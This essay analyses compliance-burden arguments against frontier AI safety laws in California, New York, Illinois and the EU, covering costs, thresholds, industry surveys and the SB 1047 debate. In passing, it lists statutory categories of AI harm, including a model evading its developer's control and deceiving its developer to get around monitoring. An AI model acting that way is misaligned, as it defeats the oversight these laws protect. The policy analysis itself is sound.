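# Compliance-Burden Arguments Against AI Safety Oversight

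## What AI safety rules require and who objects to the cost

A compliance-burden argument holds that lawmakers should drop, delay or weaken a rule because obeying it costs too much for what it achieves. Businesses have used it against most kinds of regulation, from factory safety to data protection. Since 2024, AI developers, investors and trade groups have used it in California, New York, Washington and Brussels against safety rules for advanced AI.

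Most of those rules bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and they concern very large harms. The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition.

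Much of what these laws require began as company policy. Developers started publishing policies on severe risks in September 2023, and twenty companies eventually promised to do so under commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve that had published one by December 2025. California's legislators cited this unevenness as a reason to require publication.

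### The common duties

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on several of the nine, so this agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

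A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date of SB 53. The law lists ten matters the framework must cover, including the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those levels, and the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The company writes the framework itself, but can be penalized up to $1 million each time it violates it.

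The EU directly requires testing for dangerous capabilities. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. California does so indirectly. A large developer must describe how it assesses its models, follow that description, and publish a summary of the results when it releases a model, but the statute does not prescribe particular tests. In the voluntary policies that METR surveyed, the usual concerns are whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself.

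Developers must also report serious incidents. California's list covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and any harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but only 24 hours in all three states if lives are in imminent danger.

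The rules also require developers to keep records. In California, a developer that redacts parts of a published document must keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, it must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. According to CSIS, the EU requires compliance documentation to be kept for ten years.

Lawmakers differ more on outside audits than on any other item here. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much third parties were involved in their assessments. The EU Code calls for external evaluation but exempts providers whose model resembles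 one already accepted as safe, or who cannot find a qualified evaluator. The law firm Cooley's note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

Whistleblower protection forbids developers from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a danger or a violation. In California, large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill before the final version. New York and Illinois impose a smaller cost by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

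### Why oversight needs records

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. To check a year later whether the company did so, an auditor needs to know which version of the model the staff tested, what questions they used, what score they had decided in advance was too dangerous, what score the model got, and who approved the release. Retesting the public model would not settle this, because the developer may have changed the model or its safeguards since then. Without records, the auditor can rely only on what the company's employees remember.

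The Illinois statute follows this logic. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, and requires a report on the company's internal controls and any material departures from the law. A recital in the EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes a related point about accidents. Information that could explain a serious incident is often scattered, and staff may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn of the incident, so companies have to start keeping track beforehand.

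Oversight consists partly of paperwork, so a safety law isn't wasteful just because it produces documents. But this only justifies records that somebody will use to check something. SB 53's transparency report must state the developer's website, the model's release date and the languages it supports, none of which helps an auditor much. Including these details takes almost no extra work, because a developer may put them in the system card, the technical description that many companies already publish with a model. It matters more whether the people who receive the documents have time to read them. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and called for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's funding and staffing.

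### Training compute and thresholds

Lawmakers mostly identify frontier developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. A model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

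The 10^26 compute threshold in California, New York and Illinois dates to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The total includes compute used for the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. All three states also set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold has few duties, chiefly a basic transparency report and incident reports. The framework and risk summary requirements apply only to companies above both thresholds.

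The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, which CSIS puts at 10^23 operations, for regulating general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the basic duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. At 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds heavier duties: notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

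Compute appeals to legislators because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure how dangerous a model is until it exists. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold excludes most small firms. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this.

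Outsiders can't currently verify very well which companies the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers five to eight companies, but also claims that no current model reaches 10^26 operations. These claims are hard to reconcile, since the law covers a company only if it has trained such a model or started to. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. CSIS is more believable on whether any developer has crossed the threshold, but its count is probably too low because developers seldom publish their compute. Any estimate of the total cost of these laws therefore has to start without a reliable list of the companies that must comply.

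A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The EU chairs drafted their chapter on the assumption that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, but warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Unless the Commission adjusts the threshold, rules written for a handful of rich companies will apply to firms well behind the frontier. A fixed threshold could also miss developers whose models pose serious risks. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

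### Five claims in one argument

People who call a safety rule too burdensome may be making any of five claims: that the total cost is too high, that the wrong people pay, that the rules are unclear, that the rules conflict, or that complying doesn't improve safety. Each claim needs different evidence and suggests a different remedy.

A claim about the total cost of compliance needs a figure that covers paperwork, legal uncertainty and changes to practice, but excludes whatever the company would have spent anyway. The exclusion matters because, as Brookings observes, much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. The law adds little to their costs if that claim is true. A company that doesn't follow these practices would face a real extra cost, but it would also have the gap that the law was meant to close.

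Complaints that the wrong people pay usually concern startups, universities and open-source developers, who release their models for others to use and modify. One compliance lawyer's salary is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue but may bankrupt a firm of ten people. Thresholds address this objection for direct duties, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities, but these measures don't rule out indirect costs. Brookings reports that some venture investors worry that expectations set for the largest developers will raise costs for the young companies they fund. This could happen if, for example, large customers began to demand the same documents from every supplier, but the effect is much harder to measure than a filing fee.

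Some regulators share the complaint that the rules are vague. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her remedy was to have the legislature redraft the bill along the lines of California's law. If a rule's only fault is that it is unclear, lawmakers have a reason to clarify it but only a weak reason to repeal it.

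Law firms disagree on whether the state rules conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork", the industry's word for differing state laws that apply to one nationwide product. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the firm Wiley, contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days and calls the result "another unique state standard". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The statutes support the second pair on the main duties. The deadlines differ, but a company that reports everywhere within 72 hours will ordinarily meet both, so the difference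 makes the rules stricter but not contradictory.

Keeping track of the differences still takes work. Levi and colleagues, who advise on these laws professionally, say New York's law includes a $100 million compute-cost condition and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic risk. Both were in an earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* but are not in the final text.

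The claim that the effort yields no safety is the most serious of the five, because it would count against even a cheap rule. Brookings leaves open whether transparency reports will be informative or become boilerplate. Safety advocates share this worry, but while opponents of the rule want fewer documents, advocates may want an auditor to check them, which raises the total cost.

### The actors

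The rules apply directly to frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but not all of them object. Anthropic endorsed the final version of SB 53, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit law. Their support is not neutral evidence that the rules are cheap, because a company that already does the required work pays little extra and may welcome higher costs for its rivals.

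The main investors who object to the cost are Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with large holdings in AI companies, and Y Combinator, which funds startups at their earliest stage in return for shares.

Four American trade groups recur:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents large internet and technology companies.
- TechNet is an association of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and the state capitals.
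- The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) speaks for venture capital firms.
- Chamber of Progress is an industry group with backing from technology companies and a centre-left political outlook.

Engine specifically represents startups in Washington, and Allied for Startups, a network of startup associations, does so in Brussels.

Safety organisations are on the other side. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's source. These groups have an interest in low estimates of the cost, just as the trade groups have an interest in high ones.

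Different kinds of agencies oversee these rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the attorney general brings lawsuits. New York has given the work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois to its emergency management agency and attorney general. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models in the EU.

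### The five episodes

- 2024: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.
- 2025–2026: the narrower state laws, which governors signed in California (September 2025), New York (December 2025, with final amendments in March 2026) and Illinois (July 2026).
- 2025–2026: the campaign for federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- July 2025: publication of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
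- From November 2025: the EU Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposal to simplify EU digital law, including the AI Act.

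## Paperwork, legal uncertainty and changes to practice

A company's figure for the cost of a safety rule can include three kinds of cost. Paperwork cost is the staff time and fees spent on documenting, reporting, registering and keeping records. Legal-uncertainty cost is the cost of legal advice, delay and excess caution when the company can't tell what the rule requires or whether it applies. Substantive cost is the cost of changing what the company does, such as running more tests, tightening security or delaying a release.

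The term "red tape" fits only paperwork, though critics often use it for all three. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who draft EU proposals, gives the example of an air-quality law that makes factories keep a register of their emissions and stay below a limit. Keeping the register is paperwork, but fitting new filters to meet the limit changes the business itself. If a factory reported the combined cost as red tape, readers would think that simpler forms could save most of the money, when most of it could be saved only by letting the factory pollute more.

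Governments already separate these two costs under other names. In its guidance for officials who estimate the cost of regulation, the OECD (2014) distinguishes "administrative burdens" from "substantive compliance costs", which the Commission calls adjustment costs. Neither has a separate category for legal uncertainty. The Commission counts the time firms spend learning a new rule and planning how to comply as an adjustment cost, but it puts waiting and delay under "hassle costs", which its impact assessments mostly leave out because the category is poorly defined. The UK government also excludes any "cooling effect" of regulation from its estimates of administrative burden. Official totals therefore probably omit much of the cost of legal uncertainty.

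### How governments price paperwork

European governments estimate paperwork with the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies four numbers:

administrative cost = hours per task × hourly labour cost × times per year × number of firms

The hourly labour cost is gross pay plus overheads, which the European Commission sets at 25% by default. The hours are those a "normally efficient" firm would need, and the model assumes that every firm complies. If the new rule replaces an old one, officials subtract the old rule's cost.

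They then subtract business-as-usual work, which firms would have done without the rule. Suppose an EU law requires a company to report all its greenhouse gases, and national law already required it to report carbon dioxide. Only reporting the other gases is a new burden, so the Commission's officials might treat 60% of the cost as business as usual and attribute 40% to the EU.

The same calculation works for a frontier AI law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that six developers each publish two safety reports a year, and that each report takes 500 hours of work at $120 an hour. The total cost is 500 × $120 × 2 × 6, or $720,000 a year. If 350 of the 500 hours go into a system card that the developer would have published anyway, 70% of the work is business as usual, and the law's incremental cost is the remaining 30%, or $216,000 a year.

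The business-as-usual figure is the least reliable number in the calculation, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the rule. The Commission suggests asking firms and experts, or looking at similar firms that the rule doesn't cover. But firms that dislike a rule have a reason to give a low answer, and hardly any firms outside the rule resemble a frontier developer. Current practice, by contrast, can be too high an estimate. If competition would have led a developer to cut its testing next year, a law that prevents the cut costs more than today's practice suggests, and also achieves more.

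The model has critics on both sides. Torriti, who analysed its use in Britain and the EU, argues that it could push the EU's "better regulation" agenda towards deregulation. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank that wants the EU to cut regulatory burdens faster, complains that the focus on administrative costs is too narrow. Both criticisms are plausible because the model puts a cost on only one part of what a rule does. The Commission's "one in, one out" policy requires it to offset new administrative burdens by removing old ones in the same policy area, but only to estimate adjustment costs and reduce them where it can. Officials therefore have a particular reason to look for savings in reporting and record-keeping, even where most of the cost lies elsewhere.

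### How unclear rules cost money

When rules are unclear, firms spend money on legal advice. They may also delay a product until a regulator explains the rule or someone can certify the product. To be sure they comply, some firms do more than the rule requires, while others withdraw a product or never launch it.

The European Commission found possible over-compliance when it asked small firms whether they would keep cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors for consent to tracking, if counting visitors no longer required consent. According to its staff working document for the Digital Omnibus, 37 of 61 said they would keep some form of banner, either to be transparent or to protect themselves against legal uncertainty. The answers don't separate the two motives, so they only suggest that some firms would keep paying to meet a requirement after its repeal.

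Uncertainty can lead firms to do more than a clear rule would require. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer already tests each model for four weeks before release and that each further week costs $100,000. A new law requires "adequate" testing, with a $1 million fine for falling short, and the developer's lawyers think enforcers are equally likely to demand four, six or eight weeks. Staying at four weeks carries a two-in-three chance of the fine, an expected cost of about $667,000. Six weeks costs $200,000 in extra testing plus a one-in-three chance of the fine, or about $533,000 in total. Eight weeks costs $400,000 and removes the risk, so the developer chooses eight. If the regulator had announced that six weeks was enough, the developer would have spent only $200,000.

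Now suppose the enforcers catch only three violations in ten, so the expected fine for a violation falls to $300,000. Staying at four weeks now costs $200,000 on average, compared with $300,000 for six weeks and $400,000 for eight, so the developer does not extend its testing. A clear six-week rule would have led it to test for six weeks even with such weak enforcement, because $200,000 of testing is cheaper than an expected fine of $300,000.

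Legal scholars have known since the 1980s that uncertainty can increase or decrease compliance. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that it hurts firms whichever way they respond. In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that regulators with limited resources tend to pursue the worst violations. A firm that turns out to have complied gains nothing from a wide margin of compliance, but a firm that turns out to have broken the law suffers more if the violation was serious. Greater uncertainty makes both wide margins and serious violations more likely, and only the violations affect the firm's finances. They therefore find it unsurprising that large companies lobby for clarity and will even accept less favourable rules in exchange for it.

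Some of what firms call legal uncertainty does not come from the law. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, separates uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them, and argues that the first is less of a problem than people usually think. A frontier developer might be unsure what a statute means by a catastrophic risk, whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and whether its test results satisfy the statute. Guidance can settle the first question and help with the third. Only testing the model can answer the second, which the developer would face even if the statute were perfectly clear.

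### Substantive cost is what a safety rule is for

A safety rule reduces risk mainly by making companies do something they would not otherwise have done, and this usually costs money. If a rule has no substantive cost, either every company already does what it requires or it changes only paperwork. A rule that every company already follows may still be worth having, because it stops them from abandoning the practice later.

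The European Commission draws this line in its instructions on safety plans. Some EU laws require dangerous sites to design staged evacuations and hold drills. The Commission counts the cost of collecting information about the risks and filing the plan as administrative burden, but not the cost of the design work or the drills. It also excludes the cost of tests that a product must pass to get a certificate or authorisation.

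Frontier AI laws are harder to sort into these categories. The Commission counts assessments as administrative when firms do them to generate information that the law requires. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but doesn't license models. It helps to ask whether the company would still need the work if nobody outside saw the result. A company needs test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so testing is a substantive cost, while turning those results into a public document is paperwork.

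A cost can be substantive and still be unjustified. A test can be expensive and reveal nothing useful, and the money might reduce more risk if spent elsewhere. To show this, an opponent needs evidence of what the test achieves as well as what it costs.

### One duty worked through

A law might require developers to test every new model before release and publish a report on the results. The table below uses the invented developer from the earlier examples, which releases two models a year. Enforcers would accept six weeks of testing per model but haven't said this, so the developer tests for eight. It also pays lawyers $150,000 a year for advice on what "adequate" means.

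| Component | Total cost per year | Business as usual | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork: 500 hours at $120 for each of two reports | $120,000 | $84,000 | $36,000 |
| Legal uncertainty: advice, plus two unnecessary weeks of testing per model | $550,000 | $0 | $550,000 |
| Substantive: six weeks of testing per model | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| All three | $1,870,000 | $884,000 | $986,000 |

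In this example, the fair figure for what the law adds to the developer's costs is $986,000 a year, more than half of which comes from vague drafting. Opponents and supporters could each quote a different figure that is also correct. An opponent could say that the law costs the developer $1.87 million a year, which includes $884,000 that the developer would have spent anyway. A supporter could mention only the $36,000 spent on reports, leaving out all the additional testing and legal advice.

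A rival that had never tested its models or published anything about them would face the whole $1.87 million as a new cost, including $1.2 million for the testing that the law is meant to bring about.

The table leaves out delay, which could cost more than everything in it. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the state laws, earns about $42 million a month. If a new model would add a tenth of that, holding it back for one month would postpone or lose about $4.2 million in revenue. When the developer holds the model back because a test has found a danger, this is a substantive cost and the rule is working. But longer testing can also delay safe models, unless staff can run the tests alongside other preparations for release. A full estimate would include both kinds of delay and how often each is likely to occur.

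### What firms told the European Commission in 2025

Data comparing the three components are scarce. The best available for the EU AI Act come from consultations that the Commission ran before proposing the Digital Omnibus. The consultations asked firms what they found difficult but didn't measure cost.

The European Commission ran an online panel of small and medium-sized enterprises in September and October 2025, which drew 106 contributions. For 30% of respondents, the greatest difficulty with the AI Act was uncertainty about its scope and which rules apply. Another 18% named access to standards, guidance or other compliance tools, and 13% named not knowing which authority would supervise them. Only 12% named limited resources, and 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplication of existing procedures. The firms also ranked legal and consultancy fees among their main costs, above ongoing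 monitoring and reporting.

The Commission also surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme whose members pledge to apply parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses in two weeks. 75% of respondents named ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance as challenges, and 52.5% named delays in producing technical standards. The survey also asked about costs, and the Commission based part of its savings estimate on the answers.

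A wider public consultation produced similar results. Companies developing AI cited the lack of standards, guidance and tools as the main obstacle in 62 replies, and uncertainty about scope in 52. Ten companies, a business association and two civil society groups made much the same complaints at a round table in September.

These answers are reasonably good evidence that uncertainty was a problem for the firms that took part. Firms made the same complaint in four separate exercises. The uncertainty also had an obvious cause, since the European standards bodies had missed their deadline of August 31, 2025, and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the Act. Still, the exercises aren't fully independent, because the same firms could take part in several of them and the Commission advertised the round table through the AI Pact.

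These surveys can't show how common the problem is among European firms. Participation was voluntary, and firms with a grievance had more reason to take part. Greek companies supplied 34% of the SME panel's contributions, and Polish and Spanish companies 19% each. The AI Pact percentages are consistent with about 40 answers to that question, so "75%" means roughly 30 companies. Nearly half of those surveyed had more than 750 employees. The questionnaire also combined ambiguity and lack of guidance in one option, although a requirement can be clear and still lack a technical standard.

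The low score for bureaucracy also needs to be read with care. The SME panel's percentages add up to less than 100, which suggests that each firm picked one main difficulty. If so, the 8% are the firms that found bureaucracy worst, and many others may have found it a lesser problem. More importantly, most of the Act did not yet apply in autumn 2025, so firms were mostly describing rules they had not yet had to follow. At that stage, the main difficulty is naturally working out what the rules mean. Complaints about reporting might well grow once firms have to file reports.

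The answers also provide little evidence about frontier developers. The questions mostly concerned the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and a small Greek company worried about those rules is in a very different position from a laboratory that trains the largest models.

### Matching the remedy to the cost

Each part of the compliance burden has a different remedy. Lawmakers can reduce paperwork with shorter forms, less frequent reports or a single submission that several agencies accept. They can reduce legal uncertainty with guidance, technical standards, worked examples and an office that answers questions. The cost of changing practices usually falls only if lawmakers lower the standard or exempt some companies, although cheaper testing methods can sometimes provide the same protection.

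In the invented example, abolishing the report would save the developer $36,000 a year and leave outsiders with much less to check. Guidance that six weeks of testing is enough would save $400,000 on unnecessary tests and probably most of the legal fees, without reducing the required safety work. Cutting the standard to four weeks would save $400,000 in substantive costs but also remove all the extra testing the law had added.

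Cutting paperwork can shift costs to someone else. The European Commission gives the example of the reports that banks must file on their largest exposures, which are very burdensome for the banks but vital for their supervisors. Without them, authorities would have to investigate more to get the same information, and taxpayers might have to pay for it.

Most of the help that small firms asked for addresses uncertainty about what the AI Act requires. When the European Commission asked the SME panel what would most reduce the burden of the Act, 33% chose templates and toolkits, 27% a contact point for free advice, 23% staff training and 12% more guidance documents. Because the question was about support, firms had little chance to ask for repeal. But in a separate call for evidence, respondents from all groups asked for targeted changes without a major overhaul of the Act, and considered this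 crucial for legal certainty. Rewriting a law, even to make it clearer, can leave firms unsure what they will have to do.

The Commission's proposal on AI literacy fits the complaint less well. The Act requires companies to ensure that staff who work with AI have a "sufficient" understanding of it. Firms at the round table said they couldn't tell what "sufficient" meant and asked for more guidance. The Commission proposed to drop the duty and have itself and the member states encourage training instead. It also argued that the duty did not achieve its objective. That may be right, but complaints that a word is vague are not evidence that the duty is ineffective. In *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament, Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) warn that the change may weaken governance in practice if companies give training less priority. They recommend trying guidance, standards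 and templates first, and reopening legislation only where necessary.

Such a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith. Guidance can arrive late, as the European standards did, and a company that must comply by a fixed date may reasonably ask for a postponement until it knows what to do. That request is consistent with a complaint about uncertainty if the postponement ends soon after the guidance appears. If Baker and Raskolnikov are right about how much large firms value clarity, a company whose main problem is uncertainty should be willing to accept a clear rule that is somewhat stricter than it would like. A company that rejects every clear version of a rule is probably objecting to the burden of doing what the rule requires.

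## California's SB 1047 and the claim that startups, academics and open-source developers would pay

The main objection to California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 was that much of the burden would fall on startups, academics and open-source developers. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, aimed it at companies that spend more than $100 million on training a single model, far more than those groups spend.

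### What the bill required

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required that before training a covered model, a developer secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

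Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the market price of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, those limits are $10 million and $30 million.

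Opponents and supporters often disagreed because they were describing different versions of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22, and earlier ones. The table compares the final text with the April version in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and the June version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

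| | April | After the June amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models covered | None | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million in compute |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
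| Yearly compliance statement | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies and derivatives in a person's control | The model, plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

Fine-tuning is training a finished model further on new data, and it usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A "derivative" is a copy or modified version of a covered model.

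### The objections

The earliest detailed objections concerned open source. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, which is undated but addresses the April text, came from the AI Alliance, a group whose members include IBM and Meta. The Alliance pointed out that a developer loses control of an open model once other people download it, so nobody could comply with a duty to shut down every copy. It also warned that compliance costs "may discourage open sourcing", which would deprive small companies of models they build on. It asked for a workable exemption, duties limited to models the developer controls, and specific exceptions for open-source releases.

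By the end of June, Y Combinator had organised a letter that carried the names of more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. On June 19, Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, arguing that big companies could afford the lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions and small ones could not. The R Street Institute's undated *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* addresses a version of the bill that had both the $100 million test and an exemption that legislators deleted in June. Its signatories called compliance "expensive and time consuming for many AI companies".

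After the June amendments, the computer scientist Andrew Ng described "a huge gray zone" in which developers could not tell how to obey the law. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (Ng, 2024), he predicted that some would have to hire expensive lawyers or consultants. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that large software companies have "armies of lawyers", while startups must pay outside counsel. In a letter on August 6, Engine (2024) argued that the bill would discourage model development and so reduce the competition that benefits startups. NVCA (2024) wrote in a letter the same day that compliance has "an outsized impact" on small teams. Chamber of Progress said on an undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that the bill discriminated against startups that build their own foundational models.

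Neither these opponents nor the Assembly committee estimated the cost of complying in dollars. The committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

### The August amendments and the veto

The August amendments addressed several of these objections. Legislators dropped the perjury clause and removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office with power to set thresholds and charge fees. They added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. They also shielded confidential documents sent to the attorney general from public records requests, because Andreessen Horowitz had complained that competitors could easily obtain the documents that way. The amendments made the bill stricter in one respect, by moving the start of outside audits from 2028 in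 the June version to 2026.

The Assembly passed the bill 49–15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

Newsom's (2024) veto message did not mention startups, open-source developers or compliance costs. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied the same "stringent" standards to a large model's most basic functions. He warned against curtailing innovation and asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he had called the requirements a potential burden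 on California's leading AI companies.

Newsom's main reason therefore weighs against the claim about startups, because a law that covered small models with dangerous capabilities would impose duties on developers whom SB 1047 did not cover. Opponents had lobbied him to veto the bill, and the veto message doesn't show how much that influenced him. But his stated reasons are not a finding that the bill would have hurt small developers.

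### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

The Y Combinator letter warned that developers might be jailed "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of what they had built. This was false under every version of the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied on July 1 that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but mistaken prediction about a model would not count. Andreessen Horowitz conceded a month later that this was "generally correct".

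Chamber of Progress made a similar claim on its campaign page, where it quoted an example by Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center. In the example, a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested that the chatbot's developer might be investigated for perjury, but the developer in his example has not lied to anyone and so has not committed perjury.

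Until the August amendments removed the oath, the bill did create a criminal risk for executives who lied in their compliance statements. Andreessen Horowitz argued, more reasonably, that the statement required judgments about how large a possible harm might be and whether the safety protocol might fail to prevent it. An executive who had to swear to such judgments would probably consult lawyers, who would advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the document less useful to its readers. That is a plausible effect of legal uncertainty, but the burden would have fallen on companies with models above the thresholds.

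### Moving thresholds and cheaper compute

Andreessen Horowitz and Engine argued that startups would soon cross the thresholds because computing gets cheaper. For newly trained models, however, falling prices make the $100 million threshold harder to reach. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of compute then halves, the same training run costs $50 million and falls outside the bill. A developer would have to use twice as much compute to reach the cost threshold again. The R Street coalition read the bill correctly on this point when it complained that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation.

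Cheaper compute was a real problem for fine-tuning until August, when the bill gained a $10 million cost floor for it. At the price in the example, reaching the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million. If compute became ten times cheaper, it would cost only $3 million, which many startups could afford.

Midha argued that better algorithms would soon let much smaller training runs match a model trained with 10^26 operations. This was a good objection to the April text, which also covered models of "similar or greater performance". But the June text required a model to exceed both the compute and the cost thresholds, so a model below the cost threshold was exempt however well it performed.

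Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. But it counted the compute for complete training runs, while the threshold applied to additional training on a model the bill already covered. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so startups had no model to fine-tune that would have brought them under this rule.

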